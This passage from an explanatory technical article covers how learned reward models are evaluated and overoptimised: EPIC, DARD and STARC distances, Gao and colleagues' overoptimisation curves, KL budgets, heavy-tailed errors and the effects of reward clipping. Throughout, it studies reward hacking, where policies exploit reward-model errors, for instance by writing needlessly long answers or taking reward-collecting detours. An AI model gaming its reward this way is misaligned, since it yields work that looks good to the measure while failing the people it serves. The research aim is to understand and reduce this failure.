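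Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model is then much larger than the real differences. PointMaze, where EPIC did well, is one such environment. DARD also assumes the environment's dynamics will stay the same after deployment, whereas EPIC is meant to allow for changes.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticised EPIC and DARD on theoretical grounds. EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A small EPIC distance therefore doesn't guarantee that regret is small relative to the gap between those policies. Nobody had proved any regret bound for DARD. The STARC distances ignore reward differences that can't affect behaviour in the given environment, and they bound worst-case relative regret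 from both above and below. In random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

STARC distances are hard to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but Skalse and colleagues estimated it at 0.90. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the five rewards they tested in the expected order.

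All three distances compare the learned reward with another reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain the true reward, but most applications of learned rewards don't have the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing independently trained reward models with each other instead. If several agree, they are more likely to be right, although models trained on similar data could make the same mistake.

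### Test scores for language-model rewards

For language models, researchers mostly evaluate reward models on benchmarks of answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For RLHF, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family.

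The coverage factor may help explain why best-of-N is easier to predict. Picking the best of 16 answers makes any answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the average error on the chosen answers is at most 16 times the average error on the model's ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an answer.

Even when the language model isn't trained further, the most accurate reward model isn't always the most useful. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that the reward model Skywork-PRM-7B scored only moderately at spotting errors in reasoning steps but ranked first in four of six tasks when used to guide a model's answers. The ranking of reward models also changed depending on which language model they guided.

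## How does the gap change as training goes on?

When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its true reward usually rises, peaks and then falls, while the learned reward keeps going up. The return gap can widen well before the peak, because a policy trained on the true reward would improve faster. The size of the loss depends on how much data the reward model was trained on and, above all, on which answers it scores wrongly.

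### One answer is one episode

Language-model training can be described in episodes, like training an agent to play a video game. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the set-up that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The environment presents a prompt, the model writes one response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends, so the episode return measures the quality of a single response.

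Response quality has no automatic score, and paying people to grade every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a gold reward model, a large fixed network whose output they treated as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies on the smaller models, and then graded the policies with the gold model. The design is the same as in the hidden-reward experiment, except that the labels are synthetic.

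### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To compare policies at different stages of training, Gao and colleagues measured their distance from the starting model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

For each response *y*, the logarithm compares its new probability with its old one, and the sum averages this over the new policy's responses. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If every response the new policy generates is 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

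Best-of-n sampling also shifts the output distribution, but without any training. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same response, the KL divergence is 0 for any n.

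### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The reward models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiment, each reward model learned from 90,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1.

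With d as the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. α sets the early gain, and β sets the loss that later overtakes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

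Each score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). (By the formula, α/(2β) is the distance at the maximum, though one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a score of β times that distance.

The coefficients appear only in plots, so here is a curve for reinforcement learning with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4:

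| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 49 | 7 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.78 |

More than half of the total gain comes in the first nat. The peak is broad, so stopping at 9 or 49 nats instead of 20 loses little of the gain, but at 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. This decline doesn't show up in the learned reward, which grows roughly in proportion to d and so would be far higher at 148 nats than at 20.

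### What moves the peak

Reward falls more slowly after its peak when the reward model is larger. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β shrank steadily as the size grew. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the peak reward from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly changed the test loss (0.684 against 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), but using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

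Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one.

They also found that a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far, but its gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings. A later paper, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that tuning the penalty's weight raised PPO's gold score, but not as much as training with the paper's periodically corrected reward model.

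If engineers retrain the reward model on new labels *k* times during training, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after the third.

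Among newer reward models that write out a verdict, size is a less reliable guide to how good the trained policy will be. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares models that answer immediately with models that reason first. Larger immediate-answer models trained better policies, but the effect of size was less consistent for reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on static tests but generally worked less well as the source of reward during training.

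### Where KL misleads

KL is useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one training method, but it works poorly across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, which adds to the KL without any optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

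*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a minimal example. A model chooses among three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the reward model mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1. One new policy chooses the first output 70% of the time and the other two 15% each. Its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.28 nats, but it exploits the error less than the original did. Another new policy raises the second output's probability from 33% to 40%, at the expense of the third. It exploits the error more than the original did, although its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats.

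Published KL values may not all measure the same thing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 test questions between two early checkpoints, with logged KLs of about 0.001 and 0.007. By Pinsker's inequality, a checkpoint's accuracy can differ from the starting model's by at most √(KL/2), so these two checkpoints should be within about 8 percentage points of each other. The logged KL may be an average per token (a word or word fragment) instead of a total per response, and with so few questions some of the drop could be chance.

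### How good a stand-in is a gold model?

The gold model makes thousands of measurements practical, but it leaves out the loss that arises when labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore cover only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. If a labeller prefers a response that only looks correct, the resulting loss would not appear in any gold score.

The gold and learned reward models may also make the same errors. All the networks in the 2022 study used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that substantial correlation between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to human labels. Shared errors would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. The gold model is also a trained network, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the gold model was trained on.

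Similar curves appear when other judges score the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The curve is therefore unlikely to be specific to one gold model, although GPT-4 is also a model rather than a human judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance under these methods can start to decline before the end of the first pass through the data.

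Gao and colleagues also did not train a policy on the gold reward, so their curves show how the gold reward of a policy trained on a learned reward rises and falls, but not the return gap between that policy and one trained on the gold reward.

### How far can a given dataset take a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for the law that Gao and colleagues had not found for data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of all possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. For a policy that moves at most *K* nats and has *M* comparisons to learn from, they prove that

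$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate arguments:

1. **Distance.** Moving *K* nats can raise the average of a bell-curve quantity by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive *t*. The best choice of *t* gives σ√(2K). This holds even if the policy knows the true reward.
2. **Data.** *M* comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so at best it can pick the finest of those 2pM. The highest of *N* draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

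Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to any given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 3.3σ, and moving beyond 5.3 nats can't raise this limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limits are 3.9σ and 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the maximum gain by about a fifth.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons achieves this rate of growth, up to a constant factor. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM).

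The theorem explains why true reward reaches a limit, but not why it then falls. The proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The policy's expected learned and true rewards are then equal, so optimising harder never lowers the expected true reward. This is not guaranteed for a network fitted in the ordinary way.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

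The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0%, because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. When the labels contained realistic noise, reversing about a third of them, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models with error-free labels. In either case, returns to extra labels diminish quickly.

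These tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human labels to future work. Their main tests concern the height of the peak, not its location, so the rule for setting the KL budget is supported mostly by theory. An engineer would also need a value for *p* to apply the rule, and the paper treats *p* as a stylised quantity.

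### Why random noise isn't enough

If a reward model were simply noisy, optimisation would be less effective but not harmful. Gao and colleagues work this out for a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with bell curves for both. The expected gain in true reward is then the gain in learned reward times

$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

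With equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average on the learned reward is on average 1 point better. The true reward rises half as fast as the learned one, but it never falls.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not vanishingly rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. However, the errors in the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so heavy-tailed errors are probably not the usual cause of the gap.

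Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data, a weakness that frozen reward models also showed in Atari. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

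### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of where in the quality range the reward model makes errors in *Chasing the Tail*. They rank the starting model's responses by true quality from 0 to 1, so that a response at 0.9 beats 90% of the others. The reward model uses the same range of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy again scales probabilities by e^(learned reward/λ). At λ = 0.1, the top-scoring response therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest-scoring one, so mistakes near the top matter far more.

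Their theorem shows that the KL depends only on λ, however the reward model shuffles its scores, so different reward models can be compared at the same KL. The table applies their formula to two faulty reward models. One reverses the order within the better half of the responses, and the other reverses it within the worse half. Both have an average error of 0.125. The entries are win rates against a random response from the starting model.

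| KL (nats) | Correct reward | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The policy soon catches up with one trained on the correct reward if the errors are in the worse half, but if they are in the better half, it improves a little and then loses almost everything it gained. In that second case, the return gap grows from 0.06 to 0.18 while the faulty policy is still improving, and reaches 0.48 by the last row.

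The win rate also depends on the share of responses that the reward model ranks in reverse order. Under very strong optimisation, it ends at 1 minus this share, so reversing the order of only the best tenth of responses would still leave it at 0.90. The theory also assumes that equally good responses get the same learned reward. A reward model that overrates long answers breaks this assumption and can rank a terrible response highest.

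Zhang and colleagues tried to make rewards more accurate for the best responses with rubrics, which are checklists a language model uses for grading. Training on the initial rubrics gave a win rate of 31.3% against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics to separate two good responses raised the win rate to 33.5%. Using two excellent responses raised it to 36.8%, and using four varied pairs of excellent responses raised it to 39.7%. This supports the theory, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so it may have favoured its own criteria.

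### Rare errors and common ones

How often the starting model writes an overrated response also changes the shape of the curve. Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs and two faulty reward models:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
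| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Model A overrates two rare outputs, while model B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n then gives these average true rewards:

| n | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With model A, a small sample seldom contains the overrated outputs, so the good output c is usually selected. As *n* grows, nearly every sample contains first d and then e, and these are selected instead. With model B, the worthless output a is already in half of the samples, so the true reward falls from the start.

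The true reward often rises before it falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, but Wahi notes that it also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. Wahi points out that this requires an independent measure of quality.

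Wahi chose these numbers by hand, without using a language model, but they illustrate which kind of error is easier to catch. On the starting model's ordinary outputs, model B's average error is 0.46, which any test set would reveal. Model A's is only 0.05, and a brief trial with n = 8 would more than double the true reward, so an engineer could easily approve model A and then optimise too far.

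## What does clipping do to a learned reward?

Clipping a learned reward limits how much an agent can gain from a single absurdly high prediction. It helps most when the overrated behaviour is hard to achieve or when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. If the agent can produce that behaviour at will, clipping may change nothing. It can even worsen a learned reward that ranked every behaviour correctly.

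### Hard limits and smooth ones

Clipping to the range from *a* to *b* replaces a learned reward r̂ with

$$\text{clip}(\hat r) = \min(\max(\hat r, a),\, b)$$

Clipping to limits of 0 and 1 turns a reward of 5 into 1 and −2 into 0, and leaves 0.8 unchanged. One-sided clipping uses only one limit, so a ceiling of 1 lowers 5 to 1 but leaves −2 unchanged. Smooth functions instead change every value. The sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−r̂)), squeezes all rewards into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1.

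Suppose an agent can choose among three behaviours. A and B are useful, while C is worthless but has a very high learned reward.

| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward | Clipped to [0, 1] | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Clipping doesn't change the rewards of A and B, whereas the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 0.2 to 0.04. But clipping gives every reward above the ceiling the same value, while the smooth functions keep those rewards in order.

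The effect of clipping also depends on whether an engineer limits the reward at each step or the episode's total. Suppose an episode has three steps with learned rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 5. Clipping each step to [0, 1] gives a learned return of 1.5. Clipping the total to [0, 3] gives 3, so the one inflated reward still gives the agent the maximum return.

For language models, where one response is one episode, the two are usually equivalent. But the KL penalty is spread over the tokens of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. An engineer who wants to limit only the score must clip it before subtracting the penalty, because a floor on the combined reward would limit the penalty too.

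A third option is to build the limit into the reward model's output layer. PEBBLE (Lee et al.) bounds the output of its reward networks with tanh to make reward learning more stable. The limit is therefore in place while the networks learn from the comparisons. A hard clip would work badly in the output layer, because its slope is zero outside the limits and training could not bring back a reward that had passed them.

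A bounded output layer can also limit how confidently the model can predict a preference. PEBBLE compares 50-step segments, with each step's reward between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two segments can differ by up to 100 and the model can still predict a preference with near certainty. If a whole response gets a single reward between −1 and 1, two responses can differ by at most 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula never gives a probability above about 0.88. An engineer would have to multiply the output by a constant to fit stronger preferences.

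### Why clipping can't increase the error

Suppose the true reward *r* always lies between *a* and *b*. There are three cases for any learned reward:

- If it is between the limits, clipping does nothing.
- If it is above *b*, the true reward is at most *b*, so lowering the learned reward to *b* brings it closer to the true one.
- If it is below *a*, raising it to *a* brings it closer for the same reason.

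Therefore

$$|\text{clip}(\hat r) - r| \le |\hat r - r|$$

This holds at every point, so clipping can't increase the average error or the largest error on any data. In the example, the error on C falls from 5 to 1, and the errors on A and B stay at 0.1 and 0. The sigmoid can increase errors. It turns B's correct 0.6 into 0.65, and it would turn a correct 0 into 0.5.

The proof assumes that the learned and true rewards are in the same units, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure. If Christiano and colleagues had clipped their zero-centred rewards to [0, 1], every below-average step would have received a reward of 0, even in a task whose true rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

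The right clipping limits depend on how the engineer has scaled the reward. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for robots, so limits of −1 and 1 would clip about a third of the values if they followed a bell curve. For Atari they used a standard deviation of 0.05, which would put the same limits 20 standard deviations from the average, where they would affect only extreme outliers.

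### Smaller errors, same or worse behaviour

If the agent can choose C at will, it does so with or without clipping, because C's learned reward is 5 before clipping and 1 afterwards, while A's is 0.8 in both cases. The regret therefore stays at 0.9, even though clipping reduces the largest error by four fifths. The general regret bound shrinks by the same proportion, but an error of 1 is still too large for the bound to rule out any possible regret. Clipping learned rewards at the highest possible true reward can at best make an overrated behaviour tie with a good one.

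The result changes if C is difficult. Suppose an attempt at C succeeds one time in five, and a failed attempt earns zero learned reward and zero true reward. Without clipping, the expected learned reward of attempting C is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, which is still higher than A's. With clipping, it is 0.2, so the agent chooses A and earns a true reward of 0.9.

The agent attempts C if the chance of success is above 16% without clipping, or above 80% with it, so clipping changes the agent's choice only when the chance is between those two figures. To have this effect, clipping must apply to each outcome's reward separately. If the software clipped the expected reward of 1.0 instead, the agent would still choose C.

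Clipping can also hurt the agent while reducing every error. Suppose C isn't available and another reward model gives A and B rewards of 1.5 and 1.2, each 0.6 too high. The order is right, so the agent chooses A. After clipping to [0, 1], both rewards are 1. The errors fall to 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, but the agent can no longer tell the two apart. If it picks one at random, it loses 0.15 of true reward on average.

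### Clipping under a KL penalty

Clipping can help much more when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a starting model. Suppose the starting model chooses A 10% of the time, B 89.9% and C 0.1%. As before, the best policy under a penalty of weight λ scales each starting probability by e^(learned reward/λ).

With λ = 0.5, clipping reduces the factor for C from e^10, or about 22,000, to e^2, or about 7.4. C's final share drops from 86% to 0.2%, and the average true reward rises from 0.09 to 0.64. A policy trained on the true reward with the same penalty would average 0.65, so clipping closes almost the entire return gap. However, the starting model already averaged 0.63, so training with clipping avoids the collapse but improves the average by only 0.01.

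A weaker penalty allows more improvement but also gives C more room:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of C, unclipped | True reward, unclipped | Share of C, clipped | True reward, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.59 | 0.1% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.2% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.00 | 3% | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.00 | 32% | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 99.5% | 0.00 |

Clipping the reward delays overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it. If all learned rewards lie between *a* and *b*, and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy can't make any behaviour more than e^((b−a)/λ) times as likely as it was at the start. When b − a = 1, that limit is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 but about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Reducing the penalty can therefore undo the protection that clipping provides.

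### When errors have heavy tails

Clipping also bears on the result of Kwa and colleagues that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Their proof covers any learned reward whose probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. They construct a policy as follows:

1. Choose a very high threshold *t* and find the responses whose learned reward exceeds it.
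2. Raise the combined probability of these responses to c/t, and make all the others slightly less likely.
3. Each of the chosen responses has a learned reward above *t*, so the average learned reward rises by roughly *c* or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the starting model's probability of exceeding *t*. If the tail is heavy, this goes to zero as *t* grows.

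Suppose the starting model exceeds a reward of *t* with probability 1/t³, and the gain in learned reward is c = 10. The KL is about 0.15 nats with t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats with t = 1,000,000. If the learned reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need at least 50 nats.

With the higher threshold, the policy gives one of these extreme responses only once in 100,000 attempts, so its average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

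Clipping each response's reward limits how much a policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting model. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is *K* nats can change the average clipped reward by at most √(K/2) of the reward's range, or about 1.2% for 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding only the average reward is not enough. If the training objective applies a sigmoid to the average reward and then subtracts the KL divergence, the sigmoid is almost flat once the average is high. The policy can then gain more by moving back toward the starting model, while a few rare responses with enormous rewards keep the average up.

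A bounded reward still doesn't guarantee a good policy. To prove that true reward keeps improving as the penalty weakens, Kwa and colleagues have to assume that errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They give a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward:

- The true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
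- Responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2.
- All other responses have no error.

Extremely high learned rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As selection for learned reward gets stricter, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the average for all responses. Behaviour C is a simpler case of the same problem, because it is both the worst behaviour and the most overrated.

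The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme rewards, and two models are a small sample. For these two models, clipping would mostly guard against a problem that Kwa and colleagues didn't find.

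There is also an alternative that leaves the reward unbounded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

For α above 1, the Rényi divergence gives more weight than the KL does to responses that have become much more likely. In the example above, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL but raises the Rényi divergence with α = 2 from 11.5 to 18.4 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in learned reward for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher values of α kept the learned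 reward in better agreement with a gold reward than a KL penalty did.

### Losing real differences

If the ceiling is too low, clipping removes information that the agent needs. With a ceiling of 0.6, all three behaviours in the example would have a learned reward of 0.6, and the agent would have no reason to prefer A.

Clipping the true reward, as in the Atari work, has the same drawback. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a good heuristic for those games but not for other domains. *Return-based Scaling* describes an agent that can learn from clipped rewards and pursue them whenever this raises its unclipped score. That wouldn't work as a safeguard for a learned reward, because the agent would use the unclipped reward to decide when to ignore the clipping.

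Christiano and colleagues called clipping unsuitable for continuous control tasks, such as their simulated robot tasks, because the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning in them. For instance, if a robot's reward is its speed in metres per second, a ceiling of 1 gives a slow walk the same reward as a sprint. They were discussing clipping the true rewards that a reward model learns to predict, and they didn't test it on a reward model's output. Clipping that output would lose the same information if the ceiling were too low. This loss need not occur in tasks such as those of the DeepMind Control Suite, where the reward at each step already lies between 0 and 1.

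For some tasks, no narrow range is suitable. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose true reward is profit. Suppose a strategy gains 1 on 99 days and loses 200 on the hundredth. It loses 1.01 a day on average, but clipping rewards to [−1, 1] would hide most of the real loss on the last day and make the strategy appear to gain 0.98 a day.

### Small errors over many steps

Clipping doesn't correct errors when the learned rewards are already within the limits. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, but the reward model gives A 0.55 and B 0.6. Clipping to [0, 1] leaves both learned rewards unchanged, so the agent still prefers B and loses 0.3 of true reward at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it earns 600 instead of 900.

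The same applies to overrated behaviour that the agent can repeat. C earns a clipped reward of 1 per step, which gives it a learned return of 1,000 over the episode, compared with 800 for A in the original example. A per-step limit therefore works against a single huge reward but not against a modest one that the agent can collect repeatedly.

### Longer and shorter episodes

Clipping to [0, 1] also makes it impossible to penalise a step. If the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends, this can favour long episodes, because an extra step never lowers the total reward. A ceiling of 0 can favour short episodes, because the agent avoids further negative rewards by ending the episode. Even adding the same constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, unless all episodes have the same length.

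*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward model is a network that estimates the probability *D* that a step came from an expert rather than the agent. The reward is often −log(1−D), which is never negative. In the paper's example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The first move earns about 0.30, the second about 0.48, and going back from state 2 to state 1 earns about 0.

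With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a learned return of 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing collects the first reward twice and has a return of 1.06, so the detour looks better. No reward in this example exceeds 0.5, so clipping to [0, 1] would make no difference.

The opposite choice, log D, is never positive, so it can't reward an agent for staying alive. Kostrikov and colleagues traced both biases to the usual assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero. They also learned a reward for the state after the ending, so that ending an episode can be good or bad depending on what the expert did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead recommends rewards that can be positive or negative.

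*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward functions of this kind on six simulated control tasks. The table shows five of these functions. A score of about 1 means the agent did as well as the expert. The variable x is the network's raw output, log D − log(1−D).

| Reward | Range | Ant | Bipedal Walker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
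|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Unlimited | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid of x (equal to D) | 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| −log(1−D) | 0 and above | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| log D | 0 and below | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| e^D | 1 to 2.72 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

The sigmoid turned complete failure into success on three tasks, but its ceiling is probably not the reason, since the reward −log(1−D) has no ceiling and did just as well. Neither reward is ever negative. All five rewards worked in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, while in the other four tasks a fall ends the episode. The failure of x fits an observation by Kostrikov and colleagues. Early in training, the network easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so this reward is mostly negative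 and the agent learns to end episodes quickly.

A positive reward isn't enough either. With e^D, even a step that looks nothing like the expert's gets a reward of at least 1, and Wang and Li suspect this disrupts early learning. The learning algorithm also matters, since the reward x worked well in Bipedal Walker when they replaced PPO with TD3.

Wang and Li conclude that the bias towards long episodes may be less common than feared. Their tasks are a weak test of this, because staying upright helps in all four tasks where episodes can end early, and none of the six is mainly about finishing quickly. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a more direct test, which uses two versions of a small environment where the agent can end the episode or keep going. Every step earns 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an agent that always prefers long episodes, or always prefers short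 ones, will do well in one version and badly in the other.

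## Does clipping help when the reward model learns alongside the agent?

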